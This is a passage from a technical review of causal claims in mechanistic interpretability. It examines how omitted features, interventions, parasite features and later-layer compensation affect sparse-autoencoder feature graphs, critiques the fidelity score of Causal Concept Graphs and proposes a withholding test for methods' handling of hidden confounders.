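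Gradients are reliable only for edits of moderate size. The gradient predicted the right sign of the response for nearly every latent when the edit was as large as the latent's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the actual response differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents. A researcher can use gradients to choose which edges to test, then test those with actual edits.

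Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, found a similar gap between observation and intervention in translation. They looked for SAE latents that were often active at certain positions in translation prompts and that, when ablated, changed the model's internal state in a consistent direction. In both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, 22 latents passed these tests in all four language combinations tried. They then doubled each latent's activation and, separately, set it to zero. In each model, they identified only one latent that clearly improved translation when amplified and harmed it when ablated. For Gemma 2, amplifying this latent improved translation in all 23 language combinations used in further tests.

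In Gemma 3, six of the other latents also had effects in the expected directions in all four original combinations, though usually smaller ones. The count of one therefore depends on how large an effect must be to qualify. Testing both ablation and amplification was also important. Ablating another Gemma 3 latent reduced translation quality far more than ablating any other, but amplifying it also reduced quality, so it did not behave like a switch for translation.

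### Edits that reach an omitted direction

An intervention measures the effect of everything the edit changes, which may include more than the feature it is meant to change. In the four-feature example, U may still be present in the residual stream at B's layer, and C may depend on it there. If B's edit vector has a 0.2 component along U's direction, raising B by 1 also raises U by 0.2. C then rises by 0.2, although B itself has no effect on C.

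After adjusting for A, the observational data predict a change of 0.5 in C, so the do-see comparison correctly suggests that a hidden feature confounds B and C, but wrongly suggests that B affects C. Random controls of the same length would typically change C by only about 0.03, so comparing against them would make the false edge look more convincing.

If the SAE has no latent for U, feature hedging makes such a component likely, because B and U have a correlation of 0.58. The missing latent can therefore both create the false edge in the data and distort the intervention meant to test it.

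If the researcher can find U's direction, a unit vector $u$, they can remove it from the edit $d$ by using $d - (d^\top u)u$ instead. If C no longer changes, the apparent effect came through U. When U is unknown, pairs of prompts may help. For instance, adding the average difference in activations between formal and informal French texts should change B without changing whether the text is French, though that difference will also include anything else that accompanies formality.

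Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured how often an edit affects unrelated concepts. They generated sentences labelled by voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how strongly some of these were correlated in the data used to train the SAEs. Most SAE latents responded to only one concept. For each concept value, such as positive sentiment, they then set the most correlated latent to five times its highest training activation, keeping the SAE error term. They used probes on the final layer to measure the change in every concept.

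Edits usually changed the intended concept, but many also changed unrelated ones. Mueller and colleagues define selectivity as the size of the intended change divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the SAE and the correlation in the training data. Since each latent had seven to nine unrelated values, a score of 0.3 would mean that those values changed, on average, by roughly 40% to 50% as much as the target. Some of these unrelated changes may result from the unusually strong edits or from errors in the final-layer probes.

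The effect of editing two latents together was almost exactly the sum of the effects of editing each one alone, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. Two edits may therefore not interact even when each affects several concepts. This additivity may help researchers check edges. If B's edit has a 0.2 component along a known confounder, the researcher can measure the effect of steering the confounder alone and subtract 0.2 times that effect from the effect of B's edit.

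Another approach is to train the dictionary so that its directions overlap less. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) derive a bound on the unintended effects of an edit, assuming that activations are exact linear combinations of the dictionary's directions. The part of the bound that depends on the edit is proportional to

$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \neq j} (d_j^\top d_k)^2,$$

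where $\delta$ is the size of the edit to latent $j$. They therefore penalised overlap while training an SAE with 65,536 latents for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, then fine-tuned the model to work with this SAE in place.

They tested the result by swapping latents for male first names in maths problems, using 12 names and 30 problems (3,960 cases in total). With the strongest penalty, the model used the new name 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Its accuracy on the problems did not change significantly. The strongest penalty also slightly reduced other changes in the text and in the active latents, but two weaker penalties gave worse or unclear results on these measures.

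Overlap cannot disappear from such a large dictionary. The layer has 2,304 dimensions, and a standard lower bound, also used by Miller and colleagues, implies that the sum in the formula above averages at least 27 across latents. A good dictionary can spread this overlap across many pairs of latents, so that no pair interferes much. But Miller and colleagues also changed the model to fit the SAE, and passed all information at that layer through it. Their results suggest how to build a network that is easier to edit, but don't show how to check a feature graph for an existing network.

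### Directions found by searching for an effect

An edit is even more likely to affect another feature if the researcher trains the edit's direction to produce a particular effect. Distributed alignment search does this to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. It learns new coordinates for the activations so that copying a coordinate's value from one input to another changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

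Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that such a search can connect directions that the network does not connect. They call the result a parasite feature, which combines a direction that distinguishes two groups of inputs with another that controls the output. As an example, they propose an algorithm that no competent English model should follow, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. A model following it would continue "The man next to the counter" with "is", but "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

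Suppose a language model has an extra neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, but has no outgoing connections. The model also has a direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. "The man" and "the woman" have the same value along this direction because both are singular. A researcher then copies the activation for "the woman" into "the man", but only along a line at 45 degrees to both the gender neuron and the verb direction. The two inputs differ by 2 in gender and 0 in verb number, so they are $\sqrt2$ apart along this line. Moving "the man" by that distance changes both coordinates by 1. The change in verb number can turn "is" into "are", even though the model never uses the gender neuron.

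Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always create such a connection if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart and each is compact enough, even if the two directions are perpendicular. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They also found these connections in existing models. In Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates let them control verb number through the subject's gender. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same type of map appeared to find a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition. In both cases, the prompts differed along one diagonal of the two-dimensional space, while the output changed along the perpendicular diagonal. For ordinary subject-verb agreement in number, the two directions were not perpendicular, as expected if the model really uses the feature.

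To check whether the model needed the apparent carry variable, Sutter and colleagues removed its two-dimensional space. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas removing random spaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average. The space therefore seems to contribute little to the model's normal addition, even though intervening on it gives control over the answer.

The debate over such results began with an earlier case, which Makelov and colleagues described in 2024. Their edit combined a direction in the network's null space, which does not affect the output, with a direction that affects the output but is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that using the null space is not necessarily an error, because a genuine feature's direction may lie partly within it. For example, suppose a feature has direction (0.8, 0.6) in a layer, and later layers read only the first coordinate.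 An edit along the full direction uses the null space, but it makes the same change that the feature makes on ordinary inputs.

Sutter and colleagues respond that a parasite feature doesn't require the null space, since the network may use the distinguishing direction for some other task. In their view, the edit is misleading because it combines causally unrelated directions, though they define "causally unrelated" only informally. A practical test is whether the part of the edit that affects the output also varies with the feature on unedited prompts. It does in the example with direction (0.8, 0.6), but not in the gender example, because "the man" and "the woman" have the same verb number.

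Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing each edit direction before measuring its effect on Y. An SAE latent's direction is safer in this respect than a direction trained to change Y, though Sutter and colleagues suggest that an SAE might also merge two unrelated directions into one latent.

### Compensation by later layers

Interventions can also miss real edges, because later parts of the network may compensate for the edit. McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of each layer's importance in a language model. The direct effect is what a layer's output contributes to the final prediction without passing through other layers. The total effect also includes the changes in later layers that result from ablating the layer. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation could also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts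 and layers. In one example, layer 20 compensated for the ablation of attention layer 18, and later MLP layers suppressed the predicted word less strongly.

Suppose X contributes 1 to Y, but a backup feature contributes 0.8 when X is absent. Ablating X then lowers Y by only 0.2. If random edits typically change Y by 0.3, the researcher may mistake this for no effect and delete a real edge. To prevent this, they can hold the outputs of all attention and MLP layers between X and Y at their unedited values, so that Y falls by the full 1. This freezes both measured and omitted features in those layers. It also blocks any effect X has through those layers, so the researcher should measure both the direct and the total effect.

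Compensation can also distort the do-see comparison if the backup feature responds only when an ablation pushes X outside its normal range. The intervention then gives a smaller effect than observation predicts, so an unconfounded edge looks confounded. Intervening with values of X that occur naturally makes this error less likely. If the backup feature also responds to ordinary variation in X, it affects both the observational and interventional results, and they still agree.

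Ablation also misses the effect of X when another feature, R, is present and can activate Y on its own. Activating X on prompts where neither feature is present reveals the effect, as does ablating both together. An ablation that leaves Y unchanged is therefore not enough reason to delete the edge from X to Y.

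## Judging a published feature graph

Few readers of a published feature graph can reproduce it. They usually have a diagram, a description of the method and some summary scores. Five questions help them decide how much to trust the graph.

1. What did the researchers leave out? A paper should state how many features the dictionary contained, how many the graph kept, and how much of the activation the kept features reconstruct.
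2. Could the network's architecture carry each edge? The layer and token position of the two features are enough to tell.
3. Does the learning method allow for hidden causes? If it can only return a DAG, it has no way to report one.
4. Did the researchers intervene in the network itself, by editing an activation and running the later layers?
5. Does the graph survive a wider dictionary?

The architecture question is the easiest to answer, and if the answer is no, that edge needs no further checking. The question about width takes the most work. The researchers have to train a dictionary with, say, twice as many SAE latents, pair old and new latents that have similar directions, relearn the graph, and compare the edges between the paired latents. If an edge disappears, it may have been false, or a path through a new latent that mediates it may have replaced it. An edge that survives can still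 be false, because both dictionaries may lack the same confounding feature.

### Causal Concept Graphs

All 64 SAE latents in the Causal Concept Graphs of Meherab and colleagues come from one layer of GPT-2 Medium, so the architecture rules out a causal reading of any arrow. The graphs have 226 arrows for ARC-Challenge, 260 for StrategyQA and 234 for LogiQA.

The shared layer also undermines the paper's inferences from the shapes of its graphs. The paper describes the LogiQA graph as the most chain-like and considers this consistent with sequential deduction, but the network computes all the latents in such a chain at the same depth. A histogram of prompt lengths shows almost no words for LogiQA, because the dataset stores the context of each question in a separate field. If the network received only the text counted in the histogram, the LogiQA graph describes its response to nearly empty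 prompts.

The graphs omit all other layers, 192 of the dictionary's 256 latents, and whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The unreconstructed part is probably large. Reconstruction error fell from about 1.0 to 0.45 during training. If the activations had variance 1, as the starting error suggests, the full dictionary leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained, and the 64 kept latents probably leave more.

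The dictionary also had little data to learn from. Meherab and colleagues report training a separate autoencoder on 300 examples for each dataset. Each autoencoder has about 524,000 weights, while 300 averaged activation vectors contain only about 307,000 numbers. Training on other questions of the same kind might well produce different latents.

A linear DAG learner that assumes causal sufficiency then used the same 300 examples to choose among 4,032 possible arrows. Exactly 13 latents are active on each example, so the 64 most active latents are active on an average of between 15 and 61 examples each. Two latents active at those rates would, if independent, be active together on about 1 to 12 examples.

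### What the fidelity score measures

The main evidence for the learned graphs is a causal fidelity score, which averages 5.65, compared with 1.03 for a random baseline. Meherab and colleagues call the score intervention-based, but they intervene on the fitted equations and never rerun GPT-2.

Let $c_{ni}$ be the activation of latent $i$ on example $n$, and let $W_{ij}$ be the coefficient on the arrow from $i$ to $j$. The fitted equations predict latent $j$ as the sum of $W_{ij}c_{ni}$ over all $i$. To "ablate" latent $i$, Meherab and colleagues set its activations to zero in these equations. They then average the change over the set $D_i$ of latents to which $i$ has an arrow with a coefficient above 0.01. Since the equations are linear, this gives

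$$\Delta_i = \Big(\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j\in D_i} W_{ij}\Big)\sum_n c_{ni},$$

which is the latent's average outgoing coefficient multiplied by its total activation. Both numbers are known before any ablation, so the ablation adds no information.

In the four-feature example, where an omitted U drives both B and C, the learned DAG has a coefficient of 0.5 on the false arrow from B to C. Setting B to zero in the fitted equations changes the predicted C by half of B's value, although C would not change in the network. A false arrow raises the score as much as a true one with the same coefficient. The do-see comparison can reveal confounding because one side comes from observation and the other from the network, whereas here both sides come from the same regression.

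Even as a description of the fitted equations, the score is hard to interpret. It pairs 20 latents that have many outgoing arrows with 20 random ones and averages the ratio

$$\min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{chosen}}}{\max(\Delta_{\text{random}},\,0.001)},\;10\right).$$

If the random latent has no outgoing arrows, its $\Delta$ is zero and the ratio reaches its cap of 10. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that most random latents have no outgoing arrows. If half of the pairs reach the cap this way, they contribute 5 points of the 5.65, and the remaining pairs have an average ratio of only 1.3. If more than half do, that average is even lower. The score may therefore mostly reflect that some latents have outgoing arrows and others have none.

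The sparsity of the graphs alone doesn't explain the missing arrows, though Meherab and colleagues attribute them to it. In a random DAG with 226 arrows over 64 nodes, only about 14% of the nodes would have no outgoing arrow. The learned arrows must start from a minority of the latents.

The random baseline also seems inconsistent with the formula. If half of the latents have no outgoing arrows, applying the formula to pairs of random latents should give at least 2.75, because a quarter of the pairs would reach the cap. The paper reports a baseline of 1.032 with a standard deviation of 0.034 for each of the three datasets, and describes it as close to 1 "by construction". It was presumably calculated differently.

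The learned graphs beat all the baselines with $p < 0.0001$ over 15 runs, but this only shows that their score is consistently higher. Removing the acyclicity constraint lowered the score from 5.65 to about 4.2. Meherab and colleagues interpret this drop as evidence that the constraint helps to recover a plausible causal order, but latents in a single layer have no causal order to recover.

The paper also reports tests with different numbers of active latents, different penalties on the edges, and some parts of the method removed, but none with a different dictionary width. The abstract calls the graphs stable across random seeds, but the evidence is the small spread of the fidelity score, and the paper doesn't compare the edges from one seed to the next.

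### The authors' caveats and possible uses

Meherab and colleagues disclose several of these problems. They regard the capped score as a lower bound and suggest a cleaner version that draws its random latents only from those with outgoing arrows. If half of the current pairs reach the cap because of missing arrows, that version would score about 1.3. They explain that their baseline named after ROME, a method for locating and editing facts in a network, ranks latents by variance and omits ROME's tracing procedure. A classifier identified the dataset from the latents with 100% accuracy, but they suspect it relied on the prompts' format. Their other caveats concern the linear model, the single layer, the single network, and a bug in one of the correlation measurements. They advise readers to treat the graphs as partial evidence but don't list hidden common causes among their caveats.

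The graphs may still be useful without their arrowheads. An edge then means that two latents vary together in a way that the other latents in the graph don't explain linearly. If the edge also appears on new questions, the two latents probably share a cause in an earlier layer or in the prompts. A gradient search of the earlier layers might find that cause. The latents with the most edges are reasonable candidates for real interventions that measure their effect on the model's answer.

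### Three other approaches to omitted variables

In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) also build a graph over SAE latents in one layer, but each arrow runs from a latent for a broad concept to one for a more specific concept. A latent can have several parents. The arrows don't represent one latent causing another, so the architecture doesn't rule them out.

A set of latents qualifies as the parents of a child if all of them are usually active when the child is, and if their combined contribution to the activation vector resembles the child's. Suppose the child contributes (0.71, 0.71) and two parents contribute (0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71). Together the parents match the child exactly and score 1, while either one alone scores 0.5. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve, which excludes mere copies.

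The method, called an Adaptive Graph SAE, looks for omitted features in the SAE error term. If the error keeps pointing in the same direction whenever a child and its parents are active, the method reuses a matching latent or adds a new one for that direction. This is a sensible way to extend a dictionary, and none of the other graphs discussed here has an equivalent. However, the method can find only features that leave a recognisable trace in the error. Feature hedging makes them harder to find, because a latent that absorbs part of a missing feature also reduces the error that would reveal it.

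Absorption can also hide a real relation. After complete absorption, a general latent is never active together with the specific one, so it fails the first requirement for a parent. The method's correction step for absorption applies only to parents it has already found.

On artificial data with known parents, Shen and colleagues recovered every parent set exactly. In a real language model, adding or ablating their latents had stronger effects than adding or ablating ordinary SAE latents. Those interventions test the graph's nodes, but they don't show whether the arrows between them are correct.

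Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) use concepts in the text instead of activations in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*. A language model classifies texts, for example as describing migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The same model proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, such as sensitivity to light, and labels each text with the classes that each concept supports. It then rewrites the texts, changing one concept at a time, to produce more varied data. A causal discovery algorithm learns a graph from these data that leads from the text through the concepts to the prediction.

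Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues assume that the text influences the prediction only through the listed concepts, so their graph cannot show the influence of an omitted concept. For example, if the classifier also responds to the length of a description, the graph has no arrow for that influence, which may instead appear as an effect of any listed concept that tends to occur in longer descriptions. Their algorithm, $\sigma$-CG, comes from a paper on causal discovery with cycles and latent confounders, but they chose it because it handles cycles and discrete variables. The graph they report has only directed edges.

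The published results suggest that the concepts don't capture all the information the classifier uses. The classifier ran deterministically, so if they did, their exact values would determine every prediction. A logistic regression on the prediction's parents in the graph was right only 63% to 67% of the time for the three diseases, and 80% to 84% for positive and negative film reviews. This could be due to omitted concepts, errors in the labels, or interactions between concepts, which this regression leaves out.

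The rewriting step can also distort the graph. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues accept a rewritten text only if at most one or two concepts change besides the intended one. This filters out careless edits, but it also discards evidence that one concept influences others. If changing one concept really changed three others in the model, every successful edit of that concept would break the rule.

The graphs were validated by testing whether each node's parents predict it better than other sets of concepts do. The parents usually did, but false parents that result from confounding can also pass this test. In the four-feature example, C's only true parent among the measured features is D, which explains 33% of C's variance. The false DAG gives C the parents A, B and D, which together explain 50% because A and B carry information about the omitted U.

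A third approach comes from Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, who learn a dictionary and a graph together. Their model of the activation vector $x_t$ at token $t$ is

$$x_t = A z_t, \qquad z_t = \sum_{\tau>0} B_\tau z_{t-\tau} + M z_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

The vector $z_t$ contains the features, $B_\tau$ describes effects from $\tau$ tokens earlier, and $M$ describes effects within the same token. The paper claims that the model is identifiable, meaning that under stated assumptions the data determine the features and their relations, apart from harmless changes such as relabelling and rescaling.

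One assumption, which amounts to causal sufficiency, is that the components of $\varepsilon_t$ are independent of one another and across tokens. An omitted feature that represents a document's topic would violate both kinds of independence, because it affects many other features and persists from token to token.

The theorem in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings version also rules out superposition, because it assumes there are no more features than activation dimensions. The main examples come from a dictionary of 3,072 features for Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Even where the theorem applies, it identifies individual features only if the matrix $M$ also has a special sparse structure.

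Song, Sun and colleagues trained on ordinary text and read only one layer. Features in that layer can't affect one another at the same token or a later one, so neither kind of arrow can be read as causal. They found an arrow from a feature for "appeals" to one for "affirmed" in legal documents, probably because the two words tend to occur in that order in court decisions and the network represents each word as it reads it. The arrow is plausible as a description of regularities in text.

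They also measured how far the strongest coefficient stands out by dividing it by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. For legal text, their method scored 19.95, compared with 0.54 for a regression on ordinary SAE latents. Their training penalises non-zero coefficients, which shrinks the standard deviation and so tends to raise this ratio. The ratio would be just as high for an equally strong dependence produced by a shared cause.

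### A withholding test

Most of these papers evaluate their methods on data where nothing important is missing, or where nobody knows what is missing. A researcher can instead remove a known confounder, adapting the deletion test for widespread components to a single pair of features. The test needs a feature U and two later features, B and C, such that intervening on U changes both B and C, but intervening on B does not change C. A graph that includes U should have no edge between B and C. The researcher then deletes U from the data, relearns the graph with the same settings, and records whether an edge appears between B and C.

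| Result for B and C without U | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| B ↔ C | The method flags the gap |
| B o→ C | The method leaves the question open |
| B → C | The method reports a false cause |
| No edge | The method misses the dependence |

The share of trials with the first result is the method's detection rate. Methods that return only DAGs, including the one behind Causal Concept Graphs, have a detection rate of zero. The test is still informative for them because the researcher can count how many arrows deleting U adds (two in the four-feature example).

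A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a method that returned bidirected edges everywhere would detect every omitted confounder. To estimate the false-alarm rate, the researcher can delete features that each affect only one measured feature, which creates no new confounding, and count the new bidirected edges.

The result also depends on the other features in the graph. In the four-feature example with 300 inputs, FCI with layer order should return B ↔ C in about 95% of samples, failing mainly when a test wrongly indicates that A and C are dependent. If the researcher never measured A, FCI returns B o→ C, however many inputs there are. Separate rates are therefore worth reporting for pairs that have a feature like A and pairs that don't.

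The test can fail if a later layer contains another reading of the same feature as U, because the algorithm can condition on that copy, and deleting U then changes little. The researcher should also delete any copies, along with any narrower latents that divide U's role among them.

The test also needs many trials. If a method flags 15 of 20 gaps, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 51% to 91%. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser's simulated-image experiment, which left out the circle, resembles a single successful trial. The synthetic data of Song, Sun and colleagues would allow many trials, because the true graph is known and a researcher can hide any variable.

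Even a careful withholding test will probably overestimate performance on real gaps. Researchers have already found and understood the withheld features. The SAE also had a latent for U during training, so the other latents were less likely to absorb parts of U through hedging. A feature that never had its own latent may have contaminated the readings of both B and C. A stricter test would use a feature that a wide dictionary represents but a narrower one does not, and learn the graph from the narrower one.

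### Stating the assumptions

Readers could answer the five questions more easily if papers stated what their causal claims depend on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that conferences ask for this. The abstract would state whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. A separate section would list the assumptions and the evidence for each. Authors would test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or state what finding would count against it. They would also discuss what they could still conclude if the key assumptions were wrong.

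The proposal depends on distinguishing between validating a result and identifying a cause. The learned DAG in the four-feature example passes validation because it fits the data perfectly, but the data identify B's effect on C as 0.5 only if we assume that no U exists. Lin and Liu argue that interpretability papers often present a good validation score as though it established the causal claim. The fidelity score of the Causal Concept Graphs is a clear example.

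A review of ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and related methods found that none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. None included a test that could have refuted an assumption, though three included a partial check. Five treated a validation score as causal support without separating the two, and three did so in part. The two papers that kept them separate were both critiques of existing methods.

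Lin and Liu chose these ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. Their follow-up used 30 papers and two coders, and again found no section dedicated to assumptions. This second result is weak evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, where they could hardly have found such a section.

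The coders also disagreed about how much the papers disclosed. They gave the same answer for 57% of papers, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.26 (1 would be perfect). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as substituting validation for identification, depending on how they resolved disagreements. They acknowledge that the exact counts are uncertain and that their argument depends mainly on the principle that a causal claim requires assumptions.

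That principle is sound, but a feature graph needs more specific assumptions than the ones they list for sparse autoencoders. The closest is feature completeness, which means that the dictionary captures every causally relevant feature. Even with a complete dictionary, a graph over 64 of 256 latents could violate causal sufficiency. Authors should therefore state that no omitted feature is a common cause of two nodes, and that the network can carry an effect along each arrow. The second assumption was false for the graph Meherab and colleagues published, and they might have noticed this if they had written it down.

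Lin and Liu recognise that such sections could become boilerplate. Song, Sun and colleagues' work shows both the value and the limits of disclosure. In an earlier version of their paper, they relied on an existing theorem and listed its assumptions. In the NeurIPS version, they explain that their linear model can't satisfy one of those assumptions, and they prove a different theorem. They state the new theorem's conditions too, so a reader can compare 3,072 features with 768 dimensions and see that the guarantee doesn't cover the main examples.
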